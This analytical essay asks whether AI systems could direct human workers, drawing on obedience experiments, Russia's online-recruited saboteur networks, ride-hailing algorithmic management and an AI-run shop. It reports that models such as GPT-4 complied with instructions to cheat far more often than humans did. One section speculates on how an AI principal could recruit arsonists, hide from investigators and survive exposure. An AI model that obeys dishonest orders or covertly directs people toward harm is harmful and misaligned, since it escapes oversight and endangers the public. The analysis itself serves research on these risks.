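Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, replaced the professor with a robot and used the short procedure that ends at 150 volts. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 18 of the 20 people instructed by the robot pressed all ten switches, as did 18 of the 20 instructed by the professor. With such small groups, the true rates could differ by nearly 20 percentage points in either direction. People had also come to a university laboratory for a scientific study, so they may have been obeying the university and treating the robot as its representative.

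The same researchers found a clearer difference with boring work. They asked people to change the extensions of computer files, and had either a person or a humanoid robot called Pepper urge them on whenever they paused for more than ten seconds. SWPS University, where the researchers work, reports that 63 percent obeyed the robot and 75 percent obeyed the person. People changed an average of 224 files under the robot and 355 under the person. An AI principal would probably need far more tedious work than violence, so this may be the more useful of the two results.

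In four experiments with 1,701 participants, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott consistently found that people followed unethical instructions less often from an AI supervisor than from a human one. The result held in the fourth experiment, which put money at stake. They suggest that this is because people see AI supervisors as less able to think, intend and feel, and they tested this explanation by varying how much of a mind the AI and human supervisors appeared to have. The gap also depended on participants' age and their general tendency to comply without objecting.

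*Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024), a Chinese study, found that people are also less likely to follow moral advice from an AI supervisor than from a human one. Participants worried less about what the AI would think of them, which explained the difference, and they complied more when the AI seemed more human. These results make it less likely that people are specifically on guard against immoral machines. An AI supervisor may have less authority of any kind because people care less about its opinion of them.

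The University of Cologne describes experiments by a team under the economist Bernd Irlenbusch in which people who stood to profit from cheating became more dishonest when advised to cheat. The effect was the same whether an AI system or a person had written the advice. Advice to be honest had no effect from either. The participants already had a reason to cheat and the advice gave them an excuse, so they were not obeying anyone. A principal hardly needs authority over agents who already want to do the job, which is close to what Brehm and Gates concluded about public employees.

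Giving reasons may make up for some of the authority a machine lacks. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some participants joined a video call with six actors who all gave an answer that most Russians would reject, four of them before the participant spoke and two after. Others heard the same answers in recordings of a synthetic voice that they took for an AI system, either without explanation or with a sentence or two of philosophical justification.

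The AI that gave only answers had much less influence than the human majority, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. The AI that gave reasons had about as much influence as the majority, and the difference of 0.22 could be due to chance. Participants also wrote their answers down privately. In the human-majority group, 56 percent of the written answers differed from what the person had said aloud, compared with under 3 percent in the group that heard the AI's reasons. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the reasons had changed people's minds, while the majority had mostly changed what they were willing to say in front of others.

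This would matter to a principal that cannot watch its agents, since pressure that works only in public is of little use to it. But the experiment had no group in which a person gave the same reasons, so the reasons themselves may have caused the effect, with AI playing little part. Nobody had to act on the answers either. The literature on persuasion by chatbots is much larger, but most of those studies also measure opinions rather than actions.

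All these comparisons depend on telling participants that a machine is in charge. An AI system that signed its emails with a human name would avoid the loss of authority that Lanz and her colleagues measured, at least until somebody found out. A one-hour session cannot show how workers would react if they discovered after three months that their manager was software. Some might not care as long as they had been paid, while others might go back over everything it had asked them to do.

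### Replacing a person with software

A principal that has trouble getting people to obey could replace some of them with software. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, including a comparison of how human and AI agents respond to the same dishonest request. For this comparison, 390 people wrote instructions for someone else to report ten die rolls on their behalf, at one cent per spot. An honest report was worth 35 cents and a report of ten sixes was worth 60. Another 975 people then acted as the agents and could earn a bonus for following the instructions.

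In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, nearly all the human and machine agents carried out honest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, 42 percent of the human agents complied, while OpenAI's GPT-4 did so 93 percent of the time. In a second task, the agents declared income subject to a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross, and 26 percent of people and 61 percent of machine responses followed instructions to declare nothing. Many of the people who refused gave up their own bonus to report honestly.

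Köbis and colleagues also gave people the instructions written for machines, and vice versa. The gap remained, so it was not merely the result of principals phrasing their requests to machines more bluntly.

Williamson's arithmetic can be used to estimate how often a dishonest order would get through a chain of five agents if any one of them could stop it by refusing. If all five are people who each comply 42 percent of the time, the order gets through about 1 time in 77. If all five are AI agents that each comply 93 percent of the time, it gets through about 7 times in 10. Replacing only three of the five people raises the chance to about 14 percent, because the two who remain can still stop it. These figures are illustrations, since relaying an order is a different task from misreporting a die roll, and copies of the same model would tend to comply or refuse together. But they suggest that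 a principal gains most when it can replace every person who would understand what the order was for. Physical work would still require a person, and the principal would want that person's job to look harmless by itself.

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. A lie worth 25 cents may seem too trivial to refuse or to bother telling. People could behave quite differently when the alternative is losing a month's wages or going to prison, but no ethics committee would allow a proper test.

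The models reported die rolls more honestly when their instructions included a warning. The most effective warning was an explicit statement, at the end of the principal's own message, that misreporting the rolls was not permitted. General appeals to fairness had much less effect on most of the models. A company that supplies a model could try to build in a similar warning, but a principal that runs its own copy has no reason to add a warning against its own orders.

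The four models that Köbis and colleagues tested, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are also old now, having come out in 2023 or 2024. Without a warning, Llama 3.3 complied with 79 percent of the requests for full cheating on the die rolls in this round of tests, and the other three complied with 98 percent. Current models may refuse more often, because developers have had time to train them on such cases, but the newer models among these four were not consistently more likely to refuse, and GPT-4, the oldest, was the easiest to restrain.

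## Russia's saboteurs recruited online

According to European governments, Russia has paid strangers to burn down warehouses since 2022, which no ethics committee would allow in a psychology experiment. Its intelligence services find people through messaging apps and offer them a fee per task, often without ever meeting them. Russia denies this. Among well-documented human principals, Russia is probably the closest to an AI system that can only send messages and money.

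Russia turned to recruiting saboteurs online partly because European countries expelled hundreds of its intelligence officers after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The risk firm Dragonfly estimates that Russian officers carried out 64 percent of incidents before 2022 and fewer than one in ten since 2024, according to *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026).

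### From an officer to an arsonist

On the night of 20 March 2024, three young men set fire to a warehouse on an industrial estate in east London and filmed the flames. One of the units held humanitarian aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. The video reached Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old who was using the messaging app Telegram to communicate with Wagner, a Russian paramilitary group linked to the Kremlin. British investigators concluded that the three men did not know they were working for Russia (Sahuquillo, 2026, *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen*).

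The chain in such cases usually has about four layers. An intelligence officer at the top, often from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, knows the purpose of the whole campaign. Below the officer, a go-between knows who the client is. Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* (2026) describes former Wagner recruiters in this role. *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, describes a Cuban-born dance teacher in Russia who also filled it and recruited at least a dozen people for sabotage in four EU countries in 2024. The third layer is a recruiter such as Earl, who may or may not know the client. The recruit at the end knows the target and the fee, and sometimes nothing else.

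A man paid to burn a warehouse knows that he is committing a crime but may not know for whom. This differs from Oak Ridge, where the operators knew that they worked for their own government but not what they were making. Hiding the principal mainly lets the recruiter invent a client to suit the recruit, since it does not make a task like arson look harmless.

### Who took the jobs

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, and the think tank GLOBSEC keep a joint dataset of known incidents, from vandalism and reconnaissance to arson and bomb plots. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and identifies 172 perpetrators.

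| Among the 172 perpetrators | Share |
|---|---|
| No formal tie to Russian intelligence | about 95% |
| Acted with at least one other person | about 90% |
| Travelled to the target country for the job | about half |
| Had a criminal record | 26% |
| Held clearly pro-Kremlin views | 15% |
| Aged 21 or under | 15% |

Nearly all of the recruits did it for money. Even the Kremlin's sympathizers were mostly paid, often several thousand euros because they were willing to attempt bigger attacks. Most of those who travelled got only a few hundred. Recruits often began with a simple task for a very small sum, then moved on to bigger and better-paid ones, in some cases major arson or explosives. The shocks in Milgram's obedience experiments also rose in small steps. Small jobs also let a principal who cannot interview anyone find out, for little money, who follows instructions.

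Some recruits acted on a lie about the purpose of the job. After one arson attempt failed, Russian handlers offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group, falsely claiming that people of colour lived in the house. ICCT counts Earl's group among the recruits who already believed in the cause, and reports that they approached Russian intelligence themselves. According to other accounts, Wagner recruited him through its Telegram channels. Both could be true if he answered an advertisement. People who answer one may already want to do the job, like the public employees Brehm and Gates studied.

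The phrase "disposable agents", which journalists and officials often use for these people, fits the evidence poorly. In *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (2026), Schuurman analysed 145 low-level agents active between 2022 and 2025. More than a third took part in several operations, and over a quarter worked in more than one country. In *Dismissing Russian Agents as 'Disposable' Misses How Espionage Works* (The Moscow Times, 2026), Kevin Riehle, a scholar of Russian intelligence, objects to the phrase because it draws attention away from recruits who have not been caught and are moving on to harder tasks.

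Schuurman's figure of a third may be too high for recruits in general, since someone who does three jobs gives the police three chances to identify him. People who sprayed one wall and then stopped are probably missing from both datasets. But Russia reuses recruits often enough that it must be keeping track of who performed well.

Schuurman also mapped who was in contact with whom. The networks were hierarchical and compartmentalized, with handlers and intermediaries placed so that the Russian state could deny involvement. The officers weakened this deniability by not following their own security rules consistently, and in some cases investigators found direct links between them and the people who carried out the attacks.

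### What Russia got for its money

The campaign has done real damage. Polish authorities blame it for the fire that destroyed the Marywilska 44 shopping centre in Warsaw in 2024. That summer, parcels sent from Lithuania ignited at DHL sites in Leipzig, Warsaw and Birmingham, and cargo companies changed their security procedures. In November 2025 an explosion damaged a Polish railway line that carries supplies to Ukraine. A passenger train was among those affected, but nobody was hurt. If the aim was to cut off those supplies, Russia has failed. Aid still reaches Ukraine, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Russian Sabotage Rose 16% in Europe. Aid to Ukraine Still Flows* (2026).

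It is hard to tell how often the jobs succeed. *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (Vlasenko, 2025) summarizes an earlier version of the ICCT and GLOBSEC dataset, which had 110 incidents up to July 2025. Perpetrators carried out 89 of them and the authorities foiled 21, a success rate of about 80 percent. But Western officials told the Financial Times that they had stopped more plots than had succeeded. If both are right, the dataset is missing at least 69 foiled plots.

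That is quite possible. Intelligence services often keep quiet about plots they have stopped, whereas a completed attack, such as a shopping centre fire, is hard to hide. Officials also have an interest in looking effective, and the two sources may define plots differently. Even completed attacks can take years to enter the dataset, because investigators attribute them late. Of the 41 incidents that ICCT added in February 2026, 29 dated from early 2025 or before. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, but rarely identified the perpetrators.

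The campaign has continued to grow. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British think tank, counted 16 percent more Russian acts of sabotage in Europe in the twelve months to September 2026 than in the previous year, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). Dragonfly puts the increase at 62 percent, but it counts a broader category of "hybrid attacks". Cole's *Map shows how Russia has escalated sabotage attacks on NATO this year* (2026) reports that another monitoring group had counted at least 20 suspected attacks in Poland that year by early November.

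Fear may be easier to produce than physical damage. In Paris, two Moldovans painted Stars of David on buildings for a foreign handler, and more than a thousand Russian-linked bots spread the pictures online. *Tracking the hybrid threats linked to Russia across Europe* (Flannery and Lopez Garrido, 2026) reports that President Macron declared "No one is safe" in September 2026, and that some European governments have sent households advice on preparing for emergencies. Plots also use up police time. An Estonian state prosecutor told Insurance Journal (2025) that draining investigators' resources across several countries was one of Moscow's key goals.

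Participants in a workshop held by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, argued that even failed attacks serve Russia by spreading fear and testing responses. The argument has some merit, but if failures count as successes, no evidence could show that the campaign was not working. The attacks have also led Poland and Germany to close Russian consulates. None of the counts measures whether fear made voters less willing to help Ukraine.

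The pay was low. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, which came out of that workshop, reports offers of a few dollars for graffiti, $400 for installing a camera and up to $10,000 for murder. If all 172 people in the ICCT dataset had received $10,000 each, the total would have been about $1.7 million over four years, and most got far less. That excludes officers' salaries, explosives and travel, but Poland deployed thousands of soldiers in response to the railway attack alone.

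### Cheap recruits and competent ones

Earl was supposed to get £9,000 for the London fire, but his handlers reportedly paid him less because he had not waited for their final confirmation. In Lithuania in September 2024, a GRU network sent one pair of men and then another to burn equipment at a company that supplies Ukraine's army. The second pair could not get the equipment to ignite. The network also sent a Cuban man to assess the damage. Like Soviet planners, it evidently could not rely on its agents' own reports, so it needed another agent to check them.

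The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times report in which intelligence officials called the former Wagner recruiters an effective but crude tool. The recruiters knew how to talk to young men with little money, and through them the GRU could run many more operations at low cost. But the recruits were less competent than trained officers and worse at keeping secrets. *Quantity Has a Quality All of Its Own* (2025), from the American research organization CNA, compares the approach to building a system out of many cheap, off-the-shelf parts instead of a few expensive ones.

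Poland's Internal Security Agency thinks Russia has begun to pay for more skilled saboteurs. It reported in May 2026 that Russian services relied mainly on one-time recruits in 2023 but put more effort into "complex sabotage cells" in 2024 and 2025. For these cells, the services drew on organized crime and preferred former soldiers, police officers and Wagner fighters, some of whom trained in Russia. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* adds that Poland opened 69 espionage investigations in 2024 and 2025, as many as it opened from 1991 to 2023.

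The railway attack fits this description. ICCT reports that one suspect had a longer relationship with Russian intelligence and had taken part in a failed attack on a factory in Ukraine. A Ukrainian court had convicted him in his absence, but he could enter Poland because, according to the Polish interior minister, Ukraine had not shared news of the conviction.

More recently, Russia seems to have combined expert planners with cheap recruits. On 4 August 2026, a drone carrying explosives hit the wing of a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig/Halle airport but failed to detonate. Germany's interior minister thought the device showed considerable technical expertise and painstaking planning, but that "low-level" agents had carried out the attack, according to ABC News' *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* (2026).

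Zoria (2026), in *A Russian intelligence operative and a Belarusian petty criminal*, reports that one of the suspects, a petty criminal from Belarus, left a scrap of glove on the equipment that flew the drone. The planners also left traces. For *The GRU's dud drone*, Dobrokhotov and Grozev (2026) obtained phone records showing that a Russian arms dealer, who had met a GRU colonel in Moscow that January, called another suspect in July. This suspect was a small-time importer of tea and spices whose Latvian citizenship let him enter the EU freely. Replacing the petty criminal with a professional might have prevented the mistake with the glove, but not the one with the phone call. Professionals also tend to know more about their employer, so their arrest can do the employer more harm.

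### Following the money

All these people expect payment, and RUSI argues that the payments are the most exposed part of the chain. Its paper describes a Canadian teenager, recruited in 2024 to do reconnaissance in Poland, who received about $600 in Bitcoin. Analysts could trace the money only part of the way back, but he had to travel from Denmark to Poland to turn it into cash. In another case, three saboteurs each received about $1,000 in cryptocurrency from the same broker's account, and analysts traced all three payments to one source. If police had had this information in time, they could have spotted new recruits as the money reached them.

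Russian handlers had made little effort to hide either set of payments. RUSI concludes that they care more about speed than about protecting their agents, whom they often don't pay. The 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius was promised €10,000 but was given a used car.

The paper's main proposals concern the exchange offices where people turn cryptocurrency into cash. It recommends that governments make small exchanges check their customers' identity, as many already have to, and require cash desks to keep payment addresses that investigators can audit. It also recommends that police be able to freeze accounts quickly across borders and trace the money from the start of a case. RUSI also wants closer cooperation with firms that analyse cryptocurrency transactions, more investigators who can read the languages recruiters use, and joint teams of police, financial investigators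 and sanctions officials.

Other proposals address law and recruitment. EU and NATO countries have no common definition of sabotage, so a court may treat a fire set as part of a foreign campaign as minor arson. RUSI's *Instrumentalised Migration and Russia's 'Disposable Agents'* notes that one office handles a warehouse fire while another handles surveillance of a base, so nobody sees the campaign. RUSI recommends a shared definition of sabotage that covers payments. It also recommends that regulators audit Telegram's figure of 41 million monthly users in the EU, since some experts put it nearer 75 million, which would bring the app under much stricter rules. Public campaigns would warn teenagers and migrants how recruiters work, and people who reported an offer could receive a reward.

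The reward seems especially promising, because somebody who would commit arson for a few hundred euros might report the recruiter for the same amount. Tracing payments has a more basic weakness, because authorities usually identify a handler's accounts only after an arrest, when the warehouse may already have burned down.

### With an AI system as the principal

Software already does some of the recruiting. A video made in the GRU's name directed viewers to an automated Telegram account, according to RFE/RL's *The Russian Neo-Nazi Behind A Shadowy GRU Recruitment Campaign*. An AI system could take over most of the conversation. It could write to thousands of people at once in their own languages, spend months persuading someone who hesitated, and keep track of how each recruit had done on earlier tasks. The client would need fewer go-betweens, so fewer people would know who the client was.

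An AI system would still depend on whoever accepted the job. People who agree to burn a building for a stranger tend to be careless, and better messages would not have made the second pair of arsonists in Lithuania more competent. The AI system would also have to pay them in something they could spend, and an identity check at an exchange office works the same way whether a person or an AI sent the money.

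As in Grimes's leak model, the risk of exposure would grow with the number of people involved. If each recruit had a 1 percent chance of leading the police back to the AI system, a hundred recruits would have a 63 percent chance of doing so, and the police would get better with practice. For *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'*, OCCRP reporters showed officials from five security agencies a transcript of one recruiting account's messages, and officials from four of the agencies recognized the pattern from their own cases. An AI system that sent similar messages to thousands of people would give investigators many more examples to learn from.

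Russia can survive exposure because its officers are at home, out of reach of European police. After Germany publicly blamed Russia for the Leipzig attack, Russia lost a consulate and a cultural centre's contract. An AI system runs on computers that belong to somebody, and if investigators traced a fire to the system, the owner or the police could switch those computers off. To survive exposure, the system would need a state or company willing to protect it, or computers that nobody could find.

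The campaign also suits unreliable recruits unusually well, because a fire that fails to spread can still frighten people and occupy detectives. Russia can therefore accept many failures, and so could an AI system that wanted disruption. But an AI system that needed a data centre built and kept running would have to find people who turned up every day and did the work properly.

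## Ride-hailing drivers managed by software

Uber, Lyft and similar companies direct very large numbers of drivers mainly through software. The app offers a driver a passenger, shows the route, collects the passenger's rating and stops offering the driver work if enough ratings are bad. Researchers call this algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, direct, rate and discipline workers. Unlike Russia's handlers, who could make do with recruits who did one job badly, a ride-hailing company needs huge numbers of ordinary trips done properly at every hour of the day.

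Uber doesn't rely on any particular driver. Its American workforce grew from 160,000 drivers in 2014 to 400,000 a year later, according to *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016). Yet only slightly more than half of the drivers who joined in 2013 were still active about a year later. That probably made little difference to passengers, since the next driver used the same app. About 43 million people in the European Union now work through apps, including couriers, cleaners and translators, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

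Drivers know which company they work for and can see the purpose of every trip, but they often don't know how the software sets a fare or why it offered a passenger to another driver.

### From the offer to the rating

Rosenblat and Stark studied Uber drivers for nine months, up to September 2015. They collected about 1,350 items from five online forums and interviewed seven drivers. They acknowledge that people who post on forums may have more complaints than most, but the study's account of how the app worked does not depend much on the posters' opinions.

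Uber's app gave drivers about 15 seconds to accept a trip, without showing them the destination or the fare. A driver in Raleigh, North Carolina, complained of driving 15 minutes to carry someone half a mile. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare was $5. Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20 percent of the rest, which left the driver no more than $3.20 before petrol. Drivers could decline offers, but Uber typically required them to accept 80 or 90 percent and, in San Francisco, to cancel no more than 5 percent of trips. Uber has since changed some of this, and in 2022 it began showing many American drivers the fare and rough destination in advance.

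Uber's software used surge pricing to move drivers around the city. When requests outnumbered cars in a district, it multiplied fares there and coloured the district red on the drivers' map. Drivers couldn't rely on getting the higher fare. A driver who reached a district showing 3.5 times the normal fare might get a passenger from the next district at 1.5 times, or find that the surge had ended because so many other drivers had come. Experienced drivers told new ones not to chase surges.

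When a driver tried to log off, Uber told him that demand was very high and asked whether he was sure. It also forecast busy weekends in much the same words it used for measured demand. When one driver complained that what was supposed to be the biggest night of the year was very slow, a support worker replied that the prediction was based on data from previous years. Some drivers learned to distrust these messages, while others kept driving despite serious fatigue.

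After the trip, the passenger gave the driver one to five stars. Uber averaged the last 500 ratings, and a driver needed an average of about 4.6 to keep his account. Either 50 one-star ratings or 200 four-star ratings would lower an otherwise perfect average to 4.6, and drivers complained that passengers did not realize four stars was a failing grade. Some drivers received warnings based on only their last 25 or 50 trips. Over 25 trips, three one-star ratings would lower an otherwise perfect average to 4.52. Uber could deactivate a driver whose rating stayed too low, which meant suspending or closing his account.

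The ratings let Uber offer a fairly uniform service with no supervisor in the car. Drivers bought bottled water and phone chargers for passengers, and tried to guess who wanted to talk. In *Algorithms at Work* (2020), a review of research on many kinds of workplace, Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin identified six ways employers control people through software. Uber used all six with its drivers, restricting and recommending what they did, recording and rating how they did it, and replacing and rewarding them.

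### Decisions that managers kept

People at Uber still set the base fares, the commission, the kinds of car allowed and the rating a driver needed, and they could change these terms whenever they liked. The driver in Raleigh once could not work until he had accepted new conditions on his phone. When he asked why Uber's share had risen from 20 to 28 percent on its service for larger cars, support staff told him he would make more money.

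Those staff answered drivers by email, often with template replies, and had no power to negotiate. Some worked for contractors in the Philippines. Drivers called them "Uber's robots" and wrote "escalate to manager" in their messages to try to reach someone with authority. Uber had automated most of the foreman's job, but not the task of listening to workers explain what had happened.

A driver near Austin, Texas, lost about half his pay for one trip after the passenger claimed he had taken an inefficient route. Uber had a log of the route, but not of the conversation in the car. The driver's dashboard camera had recorded the passenger directing him turn by turn, and Uber restored his pay when he sent in the footage. An AI system that supervises staff by talking with them, as one does at the shop Andon Market, could at least ask the driver for his account before cutting his pay.

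### Discretion before the trip begins

In *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, Cameron and Rahman (2022) compared a ride-hailing company with an online marketplace for freelancers such as programmers and designers. Cameron drove for the ride-hailing company and held 107 interviews with 63 drivers over three years. Rahman worked and hired people on the marketplace, held 77 interviews there, and read 200 sets of messages between freelancers and customers. On both platforms, workers had the most freedom before a task began, when the customer could not yet rate them.

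Drivers tried to avoid passengers who might give them a bad rating. They phoned ahead through the app, supposedly to confirm a name, and listened for rudeness or asked about the destination. One driver cancelled a trip as soon as the passenger wrote that he was in a rush, because he would probably blame the driver for every yellow light. Cancelling slightly lowered one of the driver's scores, but he thought a bad rating would be worse.

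Freelancers went further and negotiated the rating in advance. Some refused to start without a promise of five stars, and one offered a lower price in return. The platform forbade this, but would learn of a deal only if the customer complained or someone read the messages. Soviet planners had the same trouble when farms and state buyers agreed to report a false delivery.

Workers kept this much discretion under constant monitoring because the software measured only a few things, and they could adjust their behaviour to suit the measurements. Some ride-hailing drivers raised their acceptance rates by paying friends to request trips from them. Others collected guaranteed hourly pay by parking where the app could detect them but passengers rarely requested rides. Surprise checks like those Calvo and Wellisz modelled would not have helped much, since a driver avoiding work in an empty street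 looks like one waiting for it. Amazon delivery drivers hung phones in trees near distribution centres so that the software would register the drivers as closest to the next job.

Uber also deliberately left drivers some freedom. It treated them as independent contractors, which spared it the obligations of an employer, and fixed shifts would have made that classification harder to defend. Flexibility also helped Uber attract drivers. In a survey Uber commissioned, 85 percent of drivers called it a major reason for taking the work. Uber's talk of entrepreneurship was less convincing, and none of the drivers Rosenblat and Stark interviewed saw themselves as entrepreneurs. Cameron, Conzon and Lam (2025) observe in *Selling the self* that platforms still attract workers with such stories, though the reality is often very different.

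A platform can make its scores harder to manipulate by hiding how it calculates them. Rahman's *The Invisible Cage* (2021) describes a freelance marketplace that replaced its average rating with a score whose formula it kept secret. Some freelancers experimented to find out what raised the score, and others cut back their activity on the platform. Their reaction depended on how much they relied on the platform for income and whether their score had already fallen. Secrecy made cheating harder, but it also left honest workers unsure how to improve, unlike the calutron operators at Oak Ridge, who had a dial that responded to what they did.

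### Acting together

Most drivers work alone. Cameron had little success finding interviewees through drivers, because most did not know any other drivers. *You Can't Pick Up a Phone and Talk To Someone*, a study of Uber drivers in Australia, attributes the scarcity of collective resistance in this kind of work partly to management by algorithm. Drivers make up for some of their isolation through online forums, where they compare pay, share tricks and work out what the software is doing.

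Drivers who wait in the same place can coordinate to raise fares. In 2019 drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, showed the television station WJLA how they turned off their apps together for a minute or two before flights landed. The software detected a shortage of cars and raised fares, and then everyone logged back in. The tactic worked because the drivers shared a car park and could see who was cooperating, which drivers spread across a city cannot do.

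Drivers have made more lasting gains through courts and legislation. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage and paid holidays. Massachusetts voters gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionize in 2024, and a 2025 California law gave the same right to about 800,000 drivers.

Nearly all these disputes were about pay, employment status, or unfair ratings and deactivations. Hardly anyone objected to the purpose of the work, since driving passengers is generally harmless. We therefore can't learn from ride-hailing whether people would follow harmful instructions from software, but it does show that software can push people into taking risks themselves. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organization, that they had accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and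 endanger their accounts.

### What an AI principal could copy

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, uses ride-hailing as a present-day example of AI delegating to humans. It sets out how an AI system should hand tasks to people or to other AI systems. The system would split a job into pieces until it could verify the result of each one, then let people and AI agents bid for them. A contract would settle in advance how the system would monitor the work and what it would owe the worker if it cancelled. The researchers criticize current ride-hailing and logistics systems for ignoring workers' welfare, citing research that links these systems to stress and health risks.

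Nobody has yet tried at scale to combine small, checkable pieces of work with a contract that protects both sides, but ride-hailing already resembles the first part of this design. A trip is a small piece of work that satellite positioning can largely verify. The contract is mostly missing, since Uber could change its commission without asking anyone. A principal evidently does not need such a contract to get people to work. Splitting a job into small, checkable pieces would also suit a principal with something to hide, as it suited General Groves on the Manhattan Project.

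Tomašev and colleagues also warn about the zone of indifference, the range of orders that people follow without much thought, which is much like Simon's area of acceptance. In a long chain, a harmful order can pass through several people or AI agents because each finds their own part acceptable. Tomašev and colleagues want AI agents to stop and question an order when its context is ambiguous. Ride-hailing drivers' zone of indifference seems much wider for where they go than for what they earn.

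Ride-hailing shows that software can direct hundreds of thousands of people in narrow, lawful tasks that it can measure. It is weaker evidence that software can direct more complicated work. Trips do not depend on one another, so when a driver cancels, the software can offer the trip to another driver. The passenger is also there to report bad service. On a building site, a careless electrician can delay every other trade, and faulty wiring may stay hidden behind a wall for years.

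### Deactivated without a human decision

In 2020 a French human rights group complained to the country's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) gives the number as 171. The Dutch regulator took the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and in August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber's software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings, with no human involved in the decisions.

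The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone when they seriously affect someone. The Dutch regulator fined Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions, in violations that dated from 2018 to 2022. This is the second-largest GDPR fine, after Meta's €1.2 billion (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber says it dropped these policies years ago and that humans now review such decisions, and it plans to appeal (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026).

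The fine came six years after the complaint, but deactivated drivers lose their income at once. Mistaken deactivations also seem common. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, about one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared. Workers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, and the survey did not compare algorithms with human managers, who also dismiss people unfairly.

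### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, goes further than the GDPR. If a platform controls how people work, the law presumes they are its employees unless the platform proves otherwise. The European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify one worker in five as self-employed.

Several of the EU directive's rules cover algorithmic management. Companies must tell workers in writing about automated systems by their first working day, and again before changes that affect their working conditions, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Companies may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. Workers can contest important decisions and ask a human to review them, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026)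 explains. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. Companies must consult workers' representatives before changing the systems, and must give workers a private channel to talk and organize.

How much the human decision protects drivers will depend on how carefully people make it. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court examined several earlier Uber deactivations and found that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. Someone who reviews a long list of proposed dismissals on a screen, with only the software's evidence, will probably approve nearly all of them.

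A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which EU members had until 2 December 2026 to pass. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all but four missed the deadline. Haász (2026) listed the four in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted eight countries without a published draft, including Germany and Denmark. The EU's Court of Justice can fine states that are late, and it fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a different directive.

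American law is patchier. In 2025, California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October as too broad, ten days after he signed the law that let drivers unionize. Senators introduced a similar federal bill in 2023, but it lapsed without a vote. A Seattle ordinance in force since January 2025 requires platforms to have reasonable grounds for deactivating a worker and to let the worker challenge the decision.

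## Andon Market: a shop run by an AI manager

In April 2026, Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI systems behave when they run real businesses, opened Andon Market, a small gift shop in San Francisco. An AI agent called Luna chose the stock, picked the staff and wrote their handbook. Uber's software could also direct drivers and close their accounts, but it applied rules written by people. Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, told Good Morning America that the aim was to measure how current models fail, not to argue that AI should run every shop.

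### Hiring by phone

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, at $7,500 a month according to Observer. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna, the AI manager, had a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access, and its task was to open a shop there and run it at a profit. The company's launch post, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, said that Luna could "do whatever it wanted" with the space. Luna designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a muralist. It could not unpack a box or greet anyone at the door, so it advertised for staff on the job site Indeed.

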